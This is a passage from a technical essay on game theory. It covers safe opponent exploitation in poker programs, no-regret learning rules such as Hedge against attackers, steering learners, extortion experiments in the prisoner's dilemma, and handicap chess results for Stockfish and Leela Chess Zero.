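where n is the number of times they had seen the opponent act there and s is a constant. With s = 1, one observation gives half of the maximum weight and nine give 90%. Where there are no observations, the weight is zero and the player prepares for the worst. This "data biased response" gained very little from 100 or 1,000 observed games, but it did little harm either. Johanson and Bowling also showed that it has a Bayesian meaning, as the strategy with the best worst case over all Dirichlet priors worth at most s imaginary observations.

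Li and Huang let the program choose its weight during play. It tries several values, computes the exploitability of each resulting strategy over the whole game, and uses only strategies whose exploitability stays within a fixed limit. A wrong model can then reduce its profit but can't push its average loss past the limit. With a limit of 0.15 chips a hand in Leduc hold'em, the program's loss to the feigned habit fell from 1.25 chips a hand to 0.009.

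This caution limited what the program won. Over 24 artificial opponents, it gained 0.209 chips a hand by the end of 800-hand matches, compared with 1.169 for best responses computed from the opponents' actual strategies. Twelve of the opponents made only small errors, but made them everywhere. The program found enough evidence to act against only one of these twelve in 800 hands and seven in 5,000. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent does something 28% of the time when equilibrium calls for 10%. An attacker who gets only a few encounters with a defender could confirm only much larger departures from equilibrium.

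### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, take a stricter approach, in which the player never risks more than the opponent's mistakes have already given her. They had conjectured in 2011 that no program could exploit an opponent without endangering the value of the game, and this method refuted their own conjecture. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe how it works. The player keeps a running balance k, which starts at zero. Each round, she plays the strategy that does best against her model among those with an exploitability of at most k. Then she updates the balance:

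new k = k + u(σ, τ) − v.

Here σ is the strategy she just used, v is the value of the game, and τ is the most damaging opponent strategy that fits what she saw him do. She credits herself with what σ would earn on average against τ, so a lucky deal doesn't increase her credit.

The balance can never become negative. Since σ has an exploitability of at most k, it earns at least v − k against any opponent, so the new balance is at least zero. Summing the updates over T rounds gives a final balance equal to the total of u(σ, τ) minus T × v. Because this balance is not negative, the total is at least T × v, which is what equilibrium play would have guaranteed over the match. Her true expected total is at least as high, because τ is a worst-case assumption about the opponent.

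In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the first player is using her equilibrium strategy, and her opponent bets a queen after she checks. As before, this mistake raises her average from −1/18 to +1/9, so k rises to 1/6. From her records, he also seems never to bluff, so she would like to fold her queens when he bets. Folding them would gain her 1/18 of a chip a hand if she is right, but that strategy has an exploitability of 1/9. k is large enough for her to use it for one hand. Unless he shows another mistake during that hand, k then falls to 1/18, and she has to go back to a safer strategy.

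The tally is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes he would have played perfectly with the cards he didn't hold. It also keeps him from profiting by feigning a habit, because on average he can't win back more than he lost while feigning it. If feigning the habit loses him nothing, she gets no allowance to exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, no choice is a mistake against the even mix, so k stays at zero and she can never depart from the even mix under this rule.

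Ganzfried and Sandholm's method requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a large game. Jeary and Turrini replaced v with the worst-case result of whatever strategy the player starts from. They tested this on Kuhn poker with six cards instead of three, over 1,000 hands repeated 40,000 times. One of their opponents played at random for 100 hands and then used a perfect counter-strategy for the other 900. The figures are the first player's average chips per hand:

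| Starting strategy | Guaranteed minimum | Against random play | Against random play, then counter-strategy | Against near-equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium, fixed | −0.061 | 0.141 | −0.041 | −0.061 |
| Near-equilibrium, with safe exploitation | −0.061 | 0.270 | −0.035 | −0.061 |
| Adapted from three-card game, fixed | −0.098 | 0.036 | −0.085 | −0.071 |
| Adapted from three-card game, with safe exploitation | −0.098 | 0.481 | −0.047 | −0.062 |

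The worse starting strategy gained more from exploitation because its guarantee was weaker. Its worst case is so poor that even fairly ordinary play by the opponent counts as a gift, which gives the player more to risk. Against random play it even outperformed the better strategy, but it left the player less protected.

### StratFormer and the size of the test games

StratFormer has no such guarantee. Caen and colleagues first trained it to predict opponents, then trained it on a mixture of the equilibrium action and the best response to the current opponent. They set the weight on equilibrium to 0.35 for an opponent that played perfectly and lowered it steadily to zero for opponents with an exploitability of 0.40 big blinds a hand or more. They tested the program in Leduc hold'em against 12 new artificial opponents, including one that raises too much and one that folds too much.

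StratFormer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play against twelve opponents. Most of that came from a single reckless opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain is about 0.04. StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against four of the twelve. Its largest shortfall, 0.171, came against an opponent who calls too often, and Caen and colleagues suspect that it kept bluffing even though this opponent rarely folds. StratFormer did not always find a profitable reply, even when it predicted an opponent's actions well.

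Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because, against the equilibrium strategy, it lost only 0.05 big blinds a hand more than the equilibrium strategy loses against itself. This is weak evidence of safety. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper loses nothing on average to the equilibrium strategy, an even mix of the three moves, but it is as exploitable as a strategy can be in that game.

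Hu and colleagues measured exploitability directly when they compared StratFormer with other methods in Leduc hold'em. The table shows gains and losses relative to their near-equilibrium program, as percentages of those for a full best response to the model.

| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Loss against the worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full best response | 100% | 100% | 100% |
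| Restricted Nash response | 37% | 23% | 37% |
| Data biased response | 45% | 29% | 41% |
| StratFormer | 60% | 24% | 33% |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 65% | 7% | 17% |
| Near-equilibrium program | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Hu and colleagues built SafeAdapt-Poker, which has a fixed budget for how far it may depart from its near-equilibrium strategy over a whole session. It learns to save some of that budget for later hands where exploitation may win more. Because Hu and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves, their ranking of the compromise methods is less certain than their finding that all of these methods do better than a full best response.

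These games are tiny. Six-card Kuhn poker has 24 information sets and Leduc hold'em has 936, while Jeary and Turrini put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Most of the opponents were also artificial, made by biasing an equilibrium strategy in one direction. Hu and colleagues also tested a simplified no-limit hold'em, where their program won about 0.043 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play, but they could report exact exploitability only for Leduc.

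The size of the game matters most for the guarantees. Li and Huang's program checks each candidate strategy against every possible reply, which takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em. Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance depends on a similar calculation. Both need the complete rules, as equilibrium play does, plus a model of the opponent. In a contest too large or too poorly understood for that calculation, a player can still predict and exploit an opponent, but she can't tell how much she is risking.

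## What changes when the defender learns from each attack?

Most of the artificial poker opponents that programs learned to exploit kept to one strategy. A defender who adjusts after every attack is harder to exploit. In a repeated zero-sum game, he can hold the attacker's average gain close to the value of the game, even if she knows exactly how he learns. To do this, he has to see after each attack how well each of his possible defences would have done, but he doesn't need an opponent model or an equilibrium calculation.

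### Regret and the Hedge rule

Suppose a thief raids either a vault or a shed each night, and a guard can watch only one of them. The thief takes 1 from an unguarded vault, 1/4 from an unguarded shed, and nothing from a guarded building, and the guard loses whatever she takes. At equilibrium, he watches the vault with probability 80% each night. She then averages 0.2 a night whichever building she raids, which is the value of the game to her.

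A guard who doesn't know in advance what the buildings hold can't calculate this mix, but he can learn from the raids. Let ℓ_t(d) be what he would have lost on night t with defence d, and let d_t be the defence he actually used. His regret after T nights is

R_T = Σ ℓ_t(d_t) − min_d Σ ℓ_t(d),

which is his total loss minus the total loss of the best single defence in hindsight. With a no-regret rule, R_T/T shrinks towards zero whatever the attacker does.

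A guard who always uses the defence with the best record so far will fail against an attacker who knows this rule, because she can work out which building he will watch. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every rule without randomness has the same flaw. If the two buildings are equally valuable, an attacker who can predict the guard succeeds every night, although he could have stopped her at least half the time by always watching the building she attacked more often.

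The Hedge rule, also known as multiplicative weights, avoids this by randomising. The defender picks each defence d with probability

P(d) = exp(−η L(d)) / Σ exp(−η L(d′)),

where L(d) is the total that defence d would have lost so far, the sum runs over all the defences d′, and η is the learning rate. A high learning rate makes him react faster, but it also makes him easier to push around. For a guard who expects 100 nights of raids, the recommended rate is about 0.235. He starts by watching each building half the time. After one raid on the vault he watches it with probability 56%, and after ten in a row with probability 91%.

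Over T rounds with n defences and losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's expected regret is at most √(T ln n / 2) if the learning rate η is √(8 ln n / T). *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes that this matches the known lower bound on worst-case regret, so no other rule can offer a much better guarantee. A defender who doesn't know how many rounds to expect can start with a short horizon and double it each time it runs out, which makes the bound somewhat larger.

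The limit on the attacker follows from the minimax theorem. Over T rounds, her attacks occur with certain frequencies. Whatever those frequencies are, some single defence would have held her average to v or less. The defender's expected loss is at most √(T ln n / 2) more than the total for that defence, so

attacker's average gain ≤ v + √(ln n / (2T)).

As with equilibrium play, the attacker may know the defender's probabilities but not which defence he draws. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that any no-regret rule gives a similar limit, though how fast her extra gain shrinks depends on the rule. For Hedge, the most she can average above the value of the game is:

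| Number of attacks | With 2 defences to choose from | With 1,000 defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

Payoffs run only from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.59 above the value gives almost no protection. The number of rounds needed to reach a given limit grows much more slowly than the number of defences available. A defender with 1,000 options needs about ten times as many rounds as a defender with two.

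An attacker can still gain something by predicting a defender who learns. Suppose the thief knows the guard's probabilities every night and raids whichever building offers more on average. She raids the vault for the first six nights, while he is still learning, and takes 2.2 instead of the 1.2 she would have taken if he had played the equilibrium. After that she raids the shed about four times for every raid on the vault, each time choosing the building he has come to guard slightly too little. Over 100 nights she takes 21.4, compared with 20 against a guard who played the equilibrium from the start.

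Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, prove that such timing works in many zero-sum games. The attacker splits her equilibrium mix into two unequal parts and alternates between them, so the defender is always adjusting to the part she has just used. This gains her an extra amount proportional to ηT. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) proves that an attacker who can foresee the learner's probabilities can push his regret to within a constant factor of the classical limit. That limit, averaged per attack, shrinks as the rounds go on, so even perfect prediction of the rule gains her very little per attack in a long contest.

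### One attack or many

These guarantees are about averages over many rounds, and they depend on conditions that a real defender may not meet. One is that he survives every loss. Another is that the game is "stateless", as in Hartline's standard model, meaning that what happens in one round doesn't affect the payoffs in later ones. This condition fails if, for example, a thief finds a key to the vault on her first visit, because the key changes the payoffs on her second.

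The defender also has to find out what happened, and no-regret rules can't help him if he doesn't notice that he has lost anything. Hedge uses the results that every defence would have had, including those he didn't use. Deng and colleagues note that no-regret rules also exist for learners who see only the result of their own choice, but these learners get less information in each round.

The guard also has to be able to revise his probabilities often enough. If he can do so only every ten nights, he has only ten chances to learn in 100 nights, and the limit on the thief's average gain rises from 0.059 to 0.19 above the value of the game.

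The first condition fails if a single successful attack ends the game. Suppose a defender limits each attempt to a 1% chance of success. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 63%. His average loss per attempt is low, but that doesn't help him if he can't recover from a successful attack.

An attacker who needs only one success can exploit the defender's learning by feigning a habit, much as she could against a defender who models his opponent. Suppose the thief raids the shed for 50 nights in a row. The guard, following Hedge, shifts towards the shed, and by the end he watches the vault only 5% of the time. If the thief then raids the vault, she succeeds with probability 95%, compared with 20% against the equilibrium mix. The guard has still done very well by the usual measure, since the thief has taken about 3.7 on average over the 51 nights, while equilibrium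 play would have allowed her 10.2. But if losing the vault puts him out of business, he would have been much safer ignoring the shed raids and keeping to the equilibrium.

Limited resources cause a related problem. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) reports that when players in a repeated game have budgets, no learning rule can guarantee low regret against every opponent. A defender who has spent his budget defending against early attacks can't simply switch to the better defence later. The paper instead uses a weaker goal, low regret over each stretch in which the opponent keeps to the same strategy.

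An attacker who must win many small contests gains little by predicting a defender who learns. But if one success is enough, the learning guarantee barely limits her, and the defender depends on what he prepared before the attack.

### Steering a learner

When the game isn't zero-sum, an attacker who knows the defender's learning rule can gain much more, even over a long contest. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can average by committing to a mixed strategy and letting the other side choose its best response. Under mild conditions, the attacker can get very close to this value against any no-regret learner by repeating the same mix until the defender learns to respond to it. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value is the ordinary value of the game, so the attacker can't do appreciably better than that in the long run.

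Deng and colleagues give a game in which she can. Each cell below shows the attacker's payoff, then the defender's. The 0.02 stands for any small positive number.

| | Defender: Left | Defender: Middle | Defender: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker: Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Attacker: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker wants the defender to choose Right while she plays Bottom. But if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, his best response is Middle, and she gets −2. If she commits to playing it half the time or less, she averages at most 0 however he responds. Her Stackelberg value, the most she can get by committing to a strategy first, is therefore 0.

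Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and he always picks the option with the highest total so far. She plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The totals he sees are:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +10 | −500 | 0 |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 |

He plays Left for the first 510 rounds or so, and she earns nothing. Then Left's total falls behind and he switches to Right. Middle is now the correct response to her play, but it did so badly in the first half that its total doesn't catch up until the last round. She collects 2 points in each of about 490 rounds, for an average of 0.98 a round instead of 0. Deng and colleagues show that a similar plan works against Hedge and every other "mean-based" rule, one that rarely picks an option whose total is well behind the leader's.

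The defender ends with a total payoff of 0, and no single choice would have given him more, so he has no regret. In a zero-sum game, that would also limit the attacker's gains. Here her gains don't come out of his payoffs, so his low regret doesn't limit them.

The defender can resist by using a stricter standard called swap regret. For each option, he checks whether another would have done better in the rounds where he chose it. In the example, he played Right in 490 rounds, and Middle would have earned him 490 more points in those rounds. A defender who keeps a separate record for each option he uses would notice this quickly. As Hartline explains, when he moves to Right he starts collecting fresh results for it, and the 500 old rounds no longer count against Middle. He soon switches to Middle, and the attacker gets −2.

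Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker can't average appreciably more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. If the defender has only two options, ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection. A standard method turns any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, a defender also has low swap regret if he always best-responds to calibrated forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. So a defender who predicts the attacker can be safe from steering if his forecasts are calibrated.

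The protection can take a long time to arrive. Suppose the attacker gets 1 when she plays Up and the defender plays Left. If he plays Right instead, he gets 0.01 and she gets 0. All other payoffs are 0. He should play Right, but if his swap regret is still 0.005 a round, he may be playing Left half the time, and she averages 0.5. Hartline uses a game like this to show that a mistake that barely lowers the defender's payoff can greatly raise the attacker's. He also notes that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions than no swap regret.

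Steering is a form of exploitative play in which the opponent model describes how the defender learns. The attacker needs to know both his payoffs and his learning rule. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that a learner can accept a limited amount of regret in order to respond unhelpfully while the other side experiments on him. An attacker who is unsure of the learning rule can instead commit to a strategy. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes the Stackelberg strategy as optimal against no-swap-regret learners and a robust standard in security games, though she may be able to gain more against weaker learners.

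Finding the best steering plan can also take too much computation. Assos and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method gets arbitrarily close to the best plan in every game against a defender who always chooses the option with the best record. Their proof covers only short contests, and the defender's rule isn't a no-regret rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) extends the hardness results to no-regret learners. These results give defenders only limited protection, because they concern worst cases and near-perfect plans. Deng and colleagues' plan, for example, has only two steps, and anyone can check it by hand.

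### People and extortion

People don't learn by Hedge, and experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma show one important way they differ from it. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two scores, whatever the other does. In one extortionate strategy, the player always defects after her opponent has defected. After he has cooperated, she cooperates with probability 69% if she cooperated too, and 54% if she defected. Over a long game, her average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as his does. Both average 1 if he always defects, but he averages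 1.9 and she averages 3.7 if he always cooperates. He therefore scores highest by always cooperating, even though she gets most of the benefit.

An opponent who moves towards whatever earns him more will give in to the other player's terms. Press and Dyson add that only an opponent with a theory of mind, who considers how the other player is thinking, can do better. He can refuse to cooperate until the other player offers better terms. The contest then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

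In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested this on 60 students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what the opponent was. Some programs were extortionate, while others were generous, meaning they also rewarded cooperation but were not designed to outscore the human.

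The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory predicts, but earned less than the generous programs. The strongly extortionate program averaged 1.92 points a round and the strongly generous one 2.37, with each point worth ten cents. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, compared with one person in 30 facing generosity.

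Refusing to cooperate cost participants money. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10% less cost a person about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. The programs couldn't change their strategy, so refusing couldn't win people better terms. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. An attacker who assumed that people would maximise their own payoffs would have expected about 3.7 points a round from strong extortion, nearly twice what the program got.

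But people don't always hold out against extortion. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the same two strong strategies against 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew and played 500 rounds, extortion averaged 2.94 points a round and generosity 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, extortion's average rose to 3.13, above the 3 points from constant mutual cooperation. When the game lasted only 60 rounds, or students didn't know they were playing a computer, extortion did no better than generosity, and sometimes did worse.

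Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need time to discover that cooperating pays. This makes it risky to count on human stubbornness against an AI system. But the students played against a fixed program that had no use for its winnings, and they might have reacted differently to a system they believed was trying to take something from them.

Power over the other player matters too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. Those who used extortion averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while those who didn't averaged 22.1. The players chose how to behave, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion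 only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse.

The human opponents in these experiments either punished unfairness at their own expense or accepted it, depending on whom they thought they were playing and what alternatives they had. The payoff table doesn't show how an opponent will respond, so an attacker who relies on threats or bargains has to predict it.

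### Guessing what others will guess

Attackers and defenders can also second-guess each other, as players do in rock-paper-scissors. The number-guessing game is a simple way to study how many rounds of second-guessing people go through. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so the best guess would be about 33. But if everyone expects that and picks 33, the best guess is 22. If everyone expects that too, the best guess is about 15. This reasoning stops only at 0, the game's equilibrium.

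In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Nagel studied how people actually play. The working-paper version, *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing*, reports that most first-round numbers were far from equilibrium, and explains them by supposing that people reason for only a few steps. If the average is 36, the target is 24. A player who picks 0 is 24 away and loses to anyone who picked a number from 1 to 47. A player who expects everyone else to reason as far as she does will guess too low. She wins by estimating how far the others will reason and going one step further.

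With two players, a player who picks 0, the equilibrium guess, can tie but can't lose, because two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one. With three or more players, she can lose by picking 0, so she needs to predict the group.

Nagel also found that guesses moved towards the equilibrium as people played more rounds. If everyone picked the previous round's target, an average of 36 would fall to 24, then 16, and after ten rounds to less than 1. A model of the group based on first-round guesses would soon be out of date, and the winning guess would end up very close to 0.

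## Can equilibrium play win from a losing position?

If the value of the game is worse for an attacker than doing nothing, equilibrium play only limits how much she can expect to lose. To come out ahead, she needs the defender to make mistakes, and she may have to predict them. Handicap chess, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing, comes closest to an experiment on this question.

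### Two targets and one guard

Suppose an attacker can go for target A, which is worth 3 to her, or target B, which is worth 1. The defender can guard only one of them. She takes an unguarded target, but if she picks the guarded one he captures her, which costs her 3. The game is zero-sum. If he guards A with probability g, she averages:

- attacking A: 3(1 − g) − 3g = 3 − 6g
- attacking B: g − 3(1 − g) = 4g − 3

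Both attacks average −0.6 when g is 60%, so guarding A 60% of the time is his equilibrium strategy. Hers is to attack A 40% of the time and B 60%, which averages −0.6 whichever target he guards. If she can stay away and get 0, she should. He doesn't have to hit 60% exactly, since neither attack is profitable as long as he guards A between 50% and 75% of the time. Within that range, knowing his exact probabilities wouldn't help her.

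Now suppose he worries too much about A and guards it 90% of the time. Attacking B then averages 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. Her equilibrium mix still averages −0.6 against him, because she loses more at A than she gains at B. To exploit his mistake, she has to predict it and attack only B. If the forecast is wrong and he is guarding B, she loses 3. If the forecast is right with probability p, she averages 0.6p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than 5/6.

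The cost of capture matters a great deal here. If capture costs c, the value of the game to the attacker is

v = (3 − c²) / (4 + 2c),

which gives the following results when she has to attack one of the targets:

| Cost of capture | Defender guards A | Attacker goes for A | Attacker's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | +0.75 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | +0.33 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | −0.125 |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | −0.60 |

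Equilibrium play breaks even when the penalty for capture is √3, or about 1.73. When the penalty is 1, the attacker can attack A one time in three and average +1/3 whatever the defender does, without forecasting his choice. When it is 3, she needs him to make a mistake, and in this game she also needs to know which mistake. An attacker in a losing game could also try to change the payoffs, for example by reducing the penalty for capture.

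### An extra queen against Stockfish

Chess has no hidden information and no dice, so with perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss. Nobody can calculate which for most positions, but a player who starts without a rook or a queen should lose to correct play. Every move in such a position loses to a perfect opponent, so the minimax rule ranks them all equally, even one that gives away another piece.

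Ordinary chess engines avoid this absurdity because they estimate how good a position is instead of solving it. They search for the move that leads to the best estimated position against the strongest replies they can find. That makes them a fair stand-in for equilibrium play, although nobody has proved how close they come to it.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal described playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, at various handicaps. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, titotal's estimated rating was about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3550. Masters are rated about 2200 and the best human about 2850. Stockfish had about a second per move.

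With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten against Stockfish by avoiding big blunders and trading pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, Stockfish starts those games with 30 points of material against 39. Once both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, it has 18 against 27 and fewer pieces left to set traps with. With two extra bishops, titotal won about half the games. With an extra rook, it took titotal about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. The extra rook sits in the corner early on, and by the time it came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

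So an engine that doesn't try to exploit its opponent can win from a losing position, and at rook odds it did so almost every time. With an extra queen, though, titotal could make several mistakes and still be winning. The engine didn't need to predict titotal's mistakes, because a chess player can see a mistake and then punish it. The attacker in the two-target game can't do this, since she has to choose before she sees where the guard is.

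A chess handicap is worth more to a stronger player, because weak players soon lose the extra piece. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* drew a stronger conclusion from chess. It put the rating of DeepMind's program AlphaZero at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. On those figures, losing a queen should cut the program's strength to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. This assumes that the handicap costs the same number of points however the program plays. titotal suspected that the way it plays might matter, and remarked that a human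 grandmaster giving rook odds to an amateur could do better than an engine by choosing traps that the amateur would find difficult.

### Leela's results at odds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. Volunteers have adapted it to give odds to humans on the website Lichess. Kaufman, who helps tune these versions and runs them on his home computers, is the source of many of the figures below. The games are public, but the summaries come largely from people who want the project to do well.

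Before these versions existed, Komodo had the best result of any engine giving knight odds to grandmasters at a fairly slow pace. Over three matches it won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Leela then played an unofficial match at the same handicap against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 of 18 games.

Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, played three matches against different versions of Leela in 2025. At knight odds, he won the first game, then drew two and lost thirteen of the other fifteen (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). He did better at rook odds but still lost, 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). The very fast match at queen odds was a tie.

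| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Queen | Bullet (typically about a minute) | Level |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
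| Jerusalem field, 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

The Jerusalem event is the most careful test, because the players had plenty of time, played in person and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives their average rating as 2166 and Leela's performance as 2321. Most of the players were aged 12 to 23, so their ratings probably lagged behind their strength. First-round winners moved on to knight odds instead of playing the second round at rook odds. Only two games were at knight odds, so this can't have changed the total much.

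Players had to be very accurate to beat Leela. Lichess gives each side an accuracy score by comparing its moves with Stockfish's, and nobody won with a score below 97%. Some players scored 90–92% and lost. Leela usually won through complicated tactics that a master would normally find with enough time, and obvious blunders were rare.

In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games with Leela starting without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and at least nine international masters failed. Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, had a losing record on his first day but went on to win 20–14. He said his earlier practice against the queen-odds version had helped.

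### Contempt

The developers' first change was a setting called contempt. Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position, assuming two equally strong players. Contempt adjusts those estimates for a difference in strength. For knight odds, Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* suggests setting Leela's rating to 2700 and giving it a 250-point advantage over its opponent.

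Contempt lowers Leela's evaluation of an even trade, because the trade leaves a weaker opponent with fewer ways to go wrong. In one position shown on Lichess, Leela retreats a knight to avoid a trade, although the retreat makes its position objectively worse. Contempt changes only how Leela evaluates the positions it reaches, not which moves the network prioritizes for search, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions before relying on it.

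### How search-contempt works

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a problem that contempt left. Searching more positions per move improved Leela's play at odds up to a point, then made it worse. The developers therefore limited it to about 800 positions, or "nodes", at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

The ordinary search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each position already in the tree, it follows the move a with the highest score

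Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, P(a) is the network's initial probability for it, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in that position, and k is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. As the counts grow it matters less, and the search concentrates on the moves with the best results. It applies this rule to both sides, so a deep search gives the opponent very good replies. In a losing position, it finds an answer to every trap and stops setting them.

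Joshi's method, search-contempt, limits how well the imagined opponent can play:

1. When it is Leela's turn in the tree, the search uses the ordinary rule.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, the search also uses the ordinary rule until it has visited that position a set number of times, L.
3. It then freezes the counts for the opponent's moves.
4. On every later visit it draws the opponent's move at random, with probability equal to the move's frozen count divided by L. The probabilities stay the same even if deeper search shows that one of the moves is a blunder.

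Suppose Leela can sacrifice a piece. If the opponent takes it, Leela wins 90% of the time, but if the opponent finds a quiet king move, Leela wins only 10%. Say L is 40, and the search has tried the capture 30 times and the king move 10 times when the counts freeze. From then on it rates the sacrifice at about 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. An ordinary search would keep shifting visits to the king move, and its estimate would fall towards 10%. If a solid defensive move offers a 20% chance, the ordinary search plays that move and search-contempt plays the sacrifice. The sacrifice is the better choice unless the real opponent finds the king move more than seven times in eight.

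Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent:

| Nodes per move | Ordinary search, games won | Search-contempt, games won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

At 20,000 nodes, Leela won more than three times as often when its search assumed a fallible opponent. The ordinary search did worse at 20,000 nodes than at 800. A deeper search should evaluate the position more accurately, but this one was evaluating it against a different kind of opponent from the one Leela was playing. Joshi doesn't name the opponent or give the number of games. The opponent was also a fixed program, which can't learn to expect the traps. Against humans online, Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points, which is substantial but smaller than the table might suggest.

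The method makes Leela easier to punish. In a level position from a self-play game with L set to 5, Leela chose a pawn move that the network initially rated as about even. A deeper search put the move at −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. Kaufman (2025) said in April, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, that the queen-odds version allowed the opponent 40 nodes, which probably explained some of Leela's own blunders. To win without a queen, Leela has to assume that its opponent will play rather badly. That assumption is sometimes wrong, which leaves Leela exposed, just as always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors leaves a player exposed to scissors.

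In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the discussion Kaufman began, the developer Kolby Mcgowan explains that later versions use part of the search for ordinary replies, to catch the worst blunders, and the rest for sampling from the frozen replies. The share used for sampling grows as the search continues. Even so, he says, a long enough search eventually finds the refutations of its own tricks and stops trying them.

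### Practice or prediction?

Leela's success in odds games doesn't by itself show that predicting the opponent was the cause. Ordinary engines learn from games that start with all the pieces on the board. They might play badly without a queen because such positions are unfamiliar, and in that case practicing those positions would help even with no knowledge of the opponent.

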